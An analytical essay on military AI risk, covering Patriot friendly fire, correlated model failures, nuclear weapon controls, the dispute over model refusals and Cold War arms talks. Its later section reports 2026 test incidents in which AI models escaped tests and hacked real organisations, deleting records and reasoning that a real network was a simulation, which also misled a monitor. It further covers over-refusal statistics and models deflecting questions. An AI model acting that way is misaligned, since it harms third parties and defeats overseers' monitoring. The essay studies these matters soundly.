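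The Defense Science Board put much of the blame on a mismatch between the system and the war. The largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With many batteries tracking those flights, there were millions of chances to make a mistake, and even a tiny error rate could kill someone. The board wanted operators to have more control.

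Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a few wrongly destroyed aircraft would hardly have mattered. The Army reused the engagement logic in much more crowded airspace without reconsidering the tolerance for error built into it.

After White's death the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile, so Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction caused no deaths. If several had come, it might have caused more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

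### The planner's calculation

In a hypothetical campaign, friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights and the enemy fires 10 missiles. Each missile that gets through kills 20 people, and each wrong engagement destroys an aircraft with two people aboard. If the system fires automatically, it stops 9 missiles and wrongly engages 1 flight in 10,000. If a person must confirm each shot, it stops 6 missiles and wrongly engages 1 flight in 100,000.

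| | Automatic fire | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that get through | 1 | 4 |
| Deaths on the ground | 20 | 80 |
| Friendly aircraft wrongly engaged | 4 | 0.4 |
| Deaths in the air | 8 | 0.8 |
| Expected deaths | 28 | 80.8 |

The planner chooses automatic fire. Twenty deaths per missile is a reasonable assumption. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia after a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from tracking it.

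The planner would also make the same choice if the numbers changed a lot. Automatic fire saves six more lives per missile but loses 7.2 more in the air, so it saves more lives overall if the planner expects two or more missiles. Its error rate would have to rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,300 before human confirmation did better. The Pentagon's risk matrix rates both modes as Serious because both error rates fall in its Remote band, so it can't help the planner choose between them.

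The most doubtful figure is the tenfold improvement from human confirmation. White died after commanders had added a human check. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets in the Red Sea, destroying one and missing the other by a plane's length or two. A person made that decision, and according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that watchstanders wrongly believed their identification and data-link systems were working. Hawley believes an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If confirmation merely adds delay, it lets more missiles through without saving any aircrew.

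*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study from CNA, a Virginia defence research centre, rated the risk to civilians and friendly troops from commonly feared dangers as low, because armies use weapons within a larger process. This is a fair point about most operations. But the Patriot batteries also worked within a larger process, and in 2003 that process failed at several points at once, including identification, communications and the routing of aircraft.

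### One mistake that starts a war

An arms control specialist would add a term that is missing from the table, the expected deaths from the chance that a wrong engagement starts or widens a war. Call this *w* per wrong engagement. Total expected deaths are then 28 + 4*w* with automatic fire and 80.8 + 0.4*w* with human confirmation, so human confirmation becomes the better choice once *w* exceeds about 14.7. If a wider war would kill a million people, a chance of about 1 in 68,000 per wrong engagement is enough to reverse the choice.

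That figure may overstate the case for human confirmation, because shooting down your own jets doesn't start a war. The danger comes from shooting down airliners, neutral aircraft and a rival's patrols. If only one wrong engagement in a hundred hits such an aircraft, each of those shootdowns would need about a 1 in 680 chance of starting the war for the case to hold.

A missile that gets through can also widen a war, because the government it hits may retaliate. Suppose such a missile is as likely to widen the war as a wrong engagement is. Because automatic fire lets through three fewer missiles, the break-even value of *w* then rises from 14.7 to 88, or odds of about 1 in 11,000. An arms control specialist who counted escalation from mistaken shots but not from successful attacks would make the reverse of the planner's omission.

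There are few past cases from which to estimate the odds that a shootdown starts a wider war. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the Patriot shootdowns alongside those of three airliners: Iran Air 655, which an American cruiser destroyed in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines 752 near Tehran in 2020. The three airliner shootdowns killed 764 people, and none started a wider war. But three cases are compatible with almost any odds below 60%. To show with 95% confidence that the odds were under 1 in 68,000, analysts would need about 200,000 shootdowns without a war.

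The airliners also matter because of how many people they carry. If each carried 250 people, human confirmation would be the better choice once more than about one in 17 wrong engagements hit an airliner, even if nobody retaliated.

Some measures would lower *w* whichever mode the army used. Fujimoto and Benz want rival governments to set up ways of communicating about AI failures before fielding autonomous weapons. A call explaining the mistake within minutes might do more good than a slower trigger, if the rival believed the caller.

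### One flaw in every copy

An AI safety researcher would accept the four expected wrong engagements but ask, as in the earlier example of a thousand drones, whether they would come from one shared flaw. If the errors are independent, most campaigns lose between one and seven aircraft, and about one in a thousand loses 12 or more. Now suppose that every battery runs a copy of the same model, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that some condition of the war makes all the copies misread friendly aircraft and engage 4,000 flights. The average is still four wrong engagements per campaign, but they all fall in one campaign out of 1,000, which kills 8,000 airmen.

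Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, called this danger "mass fratricide". It could come from hacking, enemy manipulation, an unexpected environment or a software error. He measured it by damage potential, the harm a weapon can do from when it starts failing until a person can correct it.

By that measure, 4,000 is too high for a real army. The 2003 coalition had about 1,800 aircraft, and operators would presumably have shut the batteries down long before most of those were destroyed. If people stopped the firing after 100 aircraft, the shared flaw would destroy 0.1 aircraft per campaign on average, compared with four lost to independent errors. Many errors at once are easier to notice than occasional ones, so a working off switch helps most against a shared flaw. If jamming has cut the link, or the operators think the targets are real, the off switch is useless and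 the researcher's worst case applies again.

Shared flaws also make past experience less informative. Forces that fought 100 campaigns with this model would have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing the flaw. If errors were independent, one campaign would probably reveal the problem.

Since 2025, several researchers have measured how often copies of the same AI model fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to a second. When both agents were instances of the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing a different vendor as well made no further significant difference.

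This result matters for the obvious proposal to have a second copy of the targeting model check every shot. If the copies' errors were independent, the check would cut wrong engagements from 4 to 0.0004. With the overlap Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, and assuming both copies fail equally often, it would cut them only to about 3.8. This estimate is rough because their agents were language models, not missile software, but it shows how far off the usual method of multiplying reliabilities can be. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument about AI safety techniques, saying that ten layers of protection that always fail together protect no better than one.

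Buying models from several companies doesn't guarantee that they fail independently either. In the data behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any direct link between them. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports too. This is a problem for an army, which would naturally pick the two best models available. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that auditors measure how models behave and whether they fail together, because counting suppliers may overstate how varied the models are.

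Human errors cluster too. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences. Officials later suspected a single Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. One pilot with a wrong belief may therefore have made the same mistake three times. But a pilot runs out of missiles, and other pilots don't share the belief unless something gives it to them, as shared software can. A Navy surface officer told reporters that the Gettysburg's identification problem was "not just a cruiser issue", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, which many of its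 warships use.

### What evidence could settle

Even if all three accept every figure above, they can still disagree about which weapon to field, and their disagreement involves questions of both fact and value.

Which harms count depends partly on how a category is defined. On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term covers American or allied forces hit by their own side. It excludes shooting down an airliner, which would also be incorrect targeting in ordinary English. A casualty table based on the Pentagon's definition would omit the cases that matter most to an arms control specialist.

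Data would narrow this dispute considerably. Air forces could pool their records of wrong engagements and near misses, sorted by who owned the aircraft. Officials from rival states could play out shootdowns in crisis exercises, although people behave differently when no one has died. Neither source would establish odds of 1 in 68,000, but they might show whether the danger from a shootdown in a tense week is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. That would often be enough to decide in the invented campaign.

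Whether an average suffices is only partly a question of attitude to risk. Losing 1,000 aircraft is more than a thousand times as bad as losing one, because it can lose the war. A planner who includes the harm of defeat is still using averages and will move towards the safety researcher's answer. The remaining disagreement is about values, namely whether a government may take a tiny chance of an unrecoverable disaster when the average favours it.

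One alternative is an absolute limit, which rules out risking certain harms whatever the expected benefit. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the "intolerable risk" thresholds now under discussion for AI draw on humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, so safety researchers are borrowing here from arms control specialists. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets its thresholds conservatively because reliable estimates are missing, though crossing one may trigger only stronger precautions, not a halt.

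Requiring human confirmation also has a worst case. If the enemy fired 100 missiles instead of 10, human confirmation would let 40 through and 800 people would die, compared with 200 under automatic fire. The real gap would probably be wider, since Hawley expects a mass attack to overwhelm operators who must approve each shot. A limit that applied only to the automatic system would not count those 600 extra deaths.

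A design change could shrink the disagreement: each battery could fire only two interceptors automatically before a person had to rearm it. With 60 batteries, a shared flaw could then destroy at most 120 aircraft. The limit would hardly matter against ten missiles spread across the batteries, but it would against a hundred aimed at one city. The right limit depends on the size of attack the planner expects, which intelligence officers can at least estimate.

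The totals also don't show who dies. Compared with human confirmation, automatic fire kills 7.2 more people in the air and saves 60 on the ground. Judging by these deaths alone, a planner would prefer confirmation only if they gave an airman's life more than eight times the weight of a soldier's or resident's. But the risk to each flyer is high. Someone who flew 50 missions would have about a 1 in 200 chance of dying from their own side's automatic fire, 50 times the yearly limit Starr proposed for people near a nuclear plant. Braun and colleagues use "risk subsidy", a term from research on self-driving cars, for a good overall balance that hides unacceptable danger in particular conditions.

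Records can show who bears the danger, and engineers can sometimes reduce it for everyone. For example, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would protect aircrews without letting any more missiles through. But records can't determine how much weight a foreigner's death should have. If a government counted each foreign death as a tenth of a death among its own people, and a wider war killed only foreigners, the odds needed to reverse the choice would change from 1 in 68,000 to 1 in 6,800.

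The last dispute is about who may accept the risk. The two men in the Tornado were British, and the battery that killed them was American. The officials who set the Patriot's criteria could accept a risk to American crews under American rules. The British inquiry had no power to change those criteria. It recommended sending its full report to the American investigating boards and having British liaison officers follow up on the American response. The people who would die in a wider war have even less say in which risks are accepted.

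Past incidents can show whether the official who signs for a weapon sees enough of the risk. After the Gettysburg incident the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group of ships. Faulty equipment, rushed training and weeks of separation from the carrier had added up. A model used in several weapons creates a similar problem, since each programme's official sees only one weapon. If incident reports showed that officials regularly missed such combined risks, there would be a good case for one official to sign for the model as a whole. It would still be unclear whether this person should be an officer, a minister or someone answerable to an international body.

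ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the conditions that make autonomy useful, speed and broken communications, are also those in which AI models are most fragile and people cannot intervene. If that minimum meant confirming every shot, legislators would be accepting about 53 more expected deaths in the invented campaign in return for less danger of escalation and of a shared failure, a choice they could defend but would have to justify to the families of the people killed.

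## Control over what: the weapon, the operator or the model

A law requiring a person to confirm every shot would give operators more control over their weapons. It would not ensure that operators follow lawful orders, that a rival's army accepts the same limit, or that the software proposing targets does what its users want. People call all of these "control", but a system can have one kind without another.

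| Control over | What it requires | A case that meets this requirement but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | It fires when its operator orders it to, and at no other time | A stolen warhead with no lock works as well for the thief as for its owner |
| The operator | People act only on orders from a lawful authority | In April 2003 an American officer acted within his authority, but his command to get ready made a Patriot launcher fire |
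| Rival states | Each keeps to limits that the others can check | Two states respect a cap on missiles, and one of them launches by accident |
| The model | It pursues what people intend | A model faithfully helps an officer plan a massacre |

In the last row, the officer wants the massacre, but the officer's government and the model's developer may not. Much of the argument over military AI is about whose intentions a model should follow when they conflict.

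### Always and never

Nuclear planners worked on control over weapons and operators for decades before anyone worried about controlling AI models. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) called their central difficulty the "always/never dilemma" in his US Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, because an arsenal that might fail is a weak deterrent. It must never work otherwise, because a single detonation could set off an escalating war.

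Protecting a country's ability to retaliate can conflict with preventing accidental or unauthorised launches. If a president authorises junior commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying the capital, but a confused or rebellious commander could start a nuclear war.

Having more warheads also affects the two aims differently. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, and each has a 10% chance of failing when ordered to detonate. About 900 would still work, which is enough for deterrence. But if each warhead also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of going off without a valid order, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% a year. Extra warheads make up for unreliable ones, but each adds to the danger of an unauthorised detonation. Extra warheads don't help if every warhead needs a code and the code system breaks down.

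President Kennedy acted on the "never" requirement in June 1962. His order, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the United States to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had placed with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The lock, now called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, writes that it guards against enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original reason for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and had put readiness first. The lock's developers dropped an earlier name that sounded more restrictive, hoping to appease the services.

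A separate mechanism deals with accidents. Sensors block detonation unless the warhead goes through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes in altitude, that its intended use would produce, so a bomb that falls off a truck does not explode.

Together these devices solved two well-defined problems, but they left much to procedure, including who holds the codes and how to send them in a war. A lock also can't check whether an order is wise or legal. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains that only the president can order nuclear use in the United States. A valid code opens the lock whether or not the president has understood the warning data.

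Feaver calls the devices hardware, the rules for using them software, and the people "wetware", and he thinks wetware matters most and hardware least. He also warns of a "paradox of control": if senior commanders restrict their subordinates so tightly that they can't do their jobs, the subordinates find ways round the rules, and the commanders may not know. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

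Engineers have long been able to build a launch system with no people in it. According to Feaver, every generation of leaders has thought that would be extremely foolish, because people add risks but can also catch mistakes.

### What carries over to AI

Militaries can adapt the locks and sensors used on nuclear weapons for autonomous weapons. A drone could stay unarmed until it received a code, and a sensor could keep it unarmed outside a set area. These measures would deal with theft and some accidents.

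The analogy weakens once the drone is unlocked. A warhead with the right code does one thing, but a drone that selects its own targets keeps making choices. It may receive an authentic and lawful order to stop a convoy, and carry it out by hitting an ambulance at the front. The "never" requirement then has to cover wrong ways of carrying out a valid order, and nobody can list them all in advance. Feaver wanted the people in a nuclear command system to do what they were supposed to, "no more and no less", but with appropriate judgement. An army would need much the same from such a drone, and a lock cannot provide it.

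Feaver's division between rules and people also does not hold for AI models. Officers can rewrite a code-handling rule without retraining the crew, or replace an unreliable officer without changing the rule. In an AI model, the rules and whatever serves as judgement depend on the same learned numbers, so changing one may change the other.

A model's refusals are the closest thing it has to a lock, and recent tests suggest that they fail on both sides of Feaver's dilemma. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests written to elicit violations of the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. But *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models tested by the company Vals AI identified military targets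 as soon as they were asked, and almost all did so once the user gave a harmless-sounding reason.

The results make sense together if models respond mainly to how a request sounds. A nuclear lock checks for a secret that an impostor doesn't have, but a model can usually judge only by what the user says. It may therefore help a liar with a plausible story and refuse an honest soldier who asks an alarming question.

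### The argument over refusal

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models refuse legitimate questions from soldiers. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that troops might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. Across 31 public models, the rate of outright refusal ranged from about 26% to 98%. DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, answered most often, 67% of the time.

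FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they conclude that such models should never refuse. Their figures overstate how often models refuse in daily use, because the veterans deliberately chose questions likely to be refused. The test also gives credit for any answer, so a model would not be marked down for helping with a war crime.

Refusals by AI models are a practical matter for American forces. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, in this year's campaign against Iran.

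Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests, ten of them unlawful. The model refuses nine of the ten, but also mistakenly refuses 2% of the lawful requests, or about 200. The staff would find that 96% of refusals were errors, while the developer could point to the nine correct ones. If each error took ten minutes of staff time, the total would be about 33 hours, a small loss if the refusals prevented nine crimes. But if one error came while missiles were in the air, it could lead to more deaths than the nine refusals prevented.

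Commanders have that last case in mind. In December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two accounts of the reply. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. Whichever account is right, Michael's question concerns the "always" side of Feaver's dilemma. A Pentagon official made the broader complaint to Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

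The commander's best argument, though, concerns authority. Voters choose the government, which answers to courts and Congress for how it uses force. A company's managers do not answer to any of them for a war. Michael said on CNBC, as Gizmodo reported, that a policy preference "baked into the model" would leave troops with ineffective weapons. A model that refuses lawful orders would also have more freedom than a general, because soldiers have only a narrow right to disobey. American courts presume that orders are lawful, and according to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), they have not accepted disobedience as a way to challenge an order unless it is clearly unlawful. An article on the legal site Lawfare warns that letting officers refuse lawful orders invites "selective obedience based on personal judgment".

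The developer's best argument is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave. People trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. If AI does the work of these people, that protection disappears. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

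Amodei argues that the best models cannot be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to a University of Oxford commentary (2026), limits built into a model protect human rights better than contract terms, because outsiders can hardly monitor what a state does in the name of national security.

One weakness in the comparison with soldiers is that copies of a model may all respond alike. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officers, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 89%. If copies of one model with the same 20% chance replace all ten, and every copy responds alike, the chance falls to 20%. A model that reliably refused such orders would be a stronger safeguard than the officers, but the Vals AI result suggests that today's models are far from reliable.

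No one can hold a model responsible for a wrong refusal, either. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that armies expect subordinates to use moral judgement and take responsibility for it, and that most people don't regard AI systems as moral agents. A law review article, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that society reserves conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments. Developers can still train a model to refuse as a safety measure without settling whether it has a conscience.

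A model that never refuses, as the commander demands, would fall below the standard the law sets for the lowest rank, because even privates must refuse clearly unlawful orders. Officers may have to refuse more than that. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, argues that their professional code requires them to obey lawful orders and disobey unethical ones, a contradiction when an order is lawful but unethical.

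Armed forces already accept some machines that are built not to act under certain conditions. A warhead, for example, is designed not to explode when someone drops it. The Pentagon chose that condition, tested it and knows when it applies. By contrast, a company decides what a chatbot will refuse, and soldiers find out while using it. Most of the practical complaint would go away if the Pentagon wrote the conditions itself, had the model send doubtful cases to a named officer, and measured how often it wrongly refused or wrongly complied before fielding it. *Claude's Constitution* leaves room for this, since it does not fully cover the models Anthropic trains for specialised uses.

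The two sides also share an interest in open refusals. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious objector that may decline an order but must not lie, secretly hold back effort or resist being shut down. According to Fortune, Michael feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it ineffective for the military. Both worry about hidden disobedience, which a commander cannot plan around. One of the more worrying findings of FitzGerald and colleagues is therefore that some models "deflect" by giving a vague answer or changing the subject. One model did so on 21% of the veterans' questions.

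The remaining disagreement is about trust in the government. A government planning to abuse its power would write refusal conditions that suited the plan, so a safeguard against that abuse has to come from somewhere else. Secrecy makes this harder to judge. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the phrase is not in the final contract, but the public can't check, because the Pentagon blacked out the corresponding passage in a later version. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has criticized AI companies, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant little or no safeguards. She also thinks private companies should not decide the limits of warfare. That leaves the decision to public institutions, which have not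 yet set those limits.

### The 2026 test incidents, read three ways

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

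Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth case and gives the fullest account. In each test, a model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
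- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned exercise, so they were obedient in the commander's sense. The Opus 4.6 case also suggests that not every refusal is a defect, because a working way to give up might have prevented the break-in.

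A system safety engineer sees a badly configured test. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so one mistake in the network settings removed the main remaining barrier. The engineer would isolate the test network, check the isolation before each run, list the permitted targets and add a second, independent safeguard. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

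This reading doesn't fit every case. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Better network settings would not have helped, because the connection was part of the test.

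The safety researcher sees misaligned conduct, and Anthropic moved from the engineer's reading towards this one. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the incidents were caused by the models' habits of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing and of persisting with a task even when this could do harm. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

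The two readings produce very different numbers. The first three incidents involved six runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500, which would fall under Remote in the Pentagon's matrix. But when Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The low figure mostly reflects how rarely a model was in such a situation, while the high ones reflect how it behaved once there. An army planning to send a model into unfamiliar networks every day should care more about the high figures, though they come from simulations and may not carry over to real conditions.

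The safety researcher would change the training, test models on tasks with no permitted solution, and stop relying on a model's own account of its actions. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads that account, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal the risk of misconduct this severe. That supports Khlaaf's doubts, reported by The Intercept, about Pentagon contracts that treat AI companies as experts in forecasting the risks of their own technology.

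An arms control specialist looks at the incidents from the victim's side. A defender would see a stranger stealing data and deleting records, and might trace the activity to an American company with military contracts. Real attackers use the same models. According to Smith (2025), Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further hostile operations up to August. None of the targets in Anthropic's account of the tests was military, so the danger is still hypothetical, but it would be much less so if a stray test reached a rival's missile-warning network during a crisis.

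The specialist would want companies and governments to warn victims quickly, through a channel like the one Fujimoto and Benz propose for AI failures. Announcing tests in advance, as armies announce exercises, might also help, but it could reveal what a new model can do. Labelling test traffic would be worse, because a real attacker could copy the label.

A warning also depends on knowing that something has happened. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A government that called a rival in July to explain the other three incidents would have said that the models mistook the real internet for a simulation. In September it would have had to retract much of that, and a suspicious rival could have taken the correction as proof that the first explanation was a lie.

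An outside investigator could make such explanations more credible. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to examine the incidents, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. That should help the engineer and the safety researcher settle how much the set-up was at fault and how much the models were. The investigation would probably do less to reassure Beijing or Moscow, since METR is an American organisation working on terms it agreed with Anthropic.

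## What Cold War talks show about shared vocabulary

A government explaining an AI failure to a rival needs an honest investigator, but the rival must also understand the explanation and have some reason to accept it. American and Soviet officials had the same problem with nuclear weapons for four decades, and much of what they said to each other is now public. If a lack of shared vocabulary was their main obstacle, they should have agreed soon after each side understood the other, whereas conflicting goals could have prevented agreement even if they understood each other perfectly.

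### An argument Moscow understood and rejected

In 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons, and they kept meeting under the village's name. Diplomats would now call these meetings Track II. The organisation didn't win a share of the Nobel Peace Prize until 1995, but Kraft and Sachse, who study its history, see signs of some success in its first decade.

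By 1964 American scientists at these meetings were arguing that missile defences could make everyone less safe. Suppose a defender must spend three dollars to counter every dollar an attacker spends on extra warheads. If one government spends $3 billion on interceptors, its rival has a reason to spend $1 billion on more missiles, and both will have spent the money without becoming safer. A government protected by missile defences might also risk striking first.

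In early 1967, British ministers told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that one side's defences push the other to develop new offensive weapons. Kosygin said he "fully understood" this view, but he thought that if every country perfected its defences, mankind could live in peace (National Security Archive, 1967). In another record of British talks with him, also published by the Archive, he asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

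Kosygin reasoned much like a military planner counting the lives an air defence system saves. The weak point was his assumption that defences could be perfected. A defence that stopped 95% of 1,000 warheads would let 50 through, and Moscow had no prospect of building one that good.

In June 1967 Kosygin met President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, the American summary, records an exchange about a speech by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. Johnson said Kosygin had misunderstood McNamara, and that Washington wanted to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that he was "still shocked" that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper. Johnson urged him to explore McNamara's views further, and over lunch McNamara explained why missile defences were destabilising. According to the National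 Security Archive (2021), Kosygin was "bemused".

The disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. McNamara mentioned the price to show that defences would fail, and Kosygin took this as a preference for cheap killing. But clearing it up would not have produced agreement, because Kosygin had already stated the American argument accurately in the talks with the British before he rejected it.

Agreement took another five years. In September 1967 McNamara announced a limited American defence, mainly against Chinese missiles. The two governments agreed in July 1968 to hold talks, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the planned meeting of leaders did not take place (State Department, *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968*). Negotiations began in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 the two sides signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each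 side two sites with no more than 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut that to one site each.

### Whether the scientists changed Moscow's mind

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler credits an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to learn from, and the experts' theories and models shaped what leaders expected. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made a related case in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), tracing how Soviet scientists who met Americans at Pugwash, and in a smaller group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, took the argument home to officials who would listen.

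The other explanation is that both governments limited missile defenses out of self-interest, without needing to be taught. The Soviet Union had finished only 64 of the 128 launchers it planned around Moscow, and an attacker could overwhelm them. In August 1969 the US Senate backed President Nixon's larger Safeguard system by one vote. With less money and weaker electronics, the Soviet government had good reason to stop the race. The US government also had its own reasons. When its officials prepared their case for the 1972 agreements, they stressed that Safeguard would stay small in any event, while Soviet factories were in full production.

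The dates suggest that teaching alone did not change Soviet policy. The argument had reached Soviet scientists by 1964 and Kosygin by early 1967, but the policy changed only when an American system became likely. The teaching may still have helped. Cost explains why Moscow wanted some limit, but it explains less well why both sides chose to leave nearly all their people undefended when they could have agreed on larger, equal defences. The years of discussion may have made leaving them undefended thinkable.

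Even then, the Soviet Union signed the treaty without adopting the whole theory behind it. It kept its interceptors around Moscow and went on building heavy missiles suited to destroying American silos. The United States did not fully accept the theory either. The historian James Cameron describes the 1972 agreements as a good fit with Thomas Schelling's idea of stability, but in his book *The Double Game* (2018) he argues that Nixon had wanted superiority and used the language of restraint because Congress would not pay for more.

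*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) links what people want from arms control to what they think causes war. People who blame arms lobbies want disarmament, people who blame the weapons themselves want stability, and people who blame hostile states want an advantage over them. The ABM Treaty gave something to all three groups. Its signatories needed to agree on what the limit of 100 interceptors meant, but not on why it was a good limit.

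The treaty's later history supports the point about specific wording. It required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government at first said that the radar tracked satellites, but in 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty. The text was much less clear about defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that the treaty allowed it to test these in space, and spent years arguing with Congress and some of the treaty's negotiators about that reading.

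### Rules for ships

In May 1967, a month before the Glassboro summit, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Crews on both sides routinely crowded the other side's ships and aimed guns at them. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, one day before the ABM Treaty.

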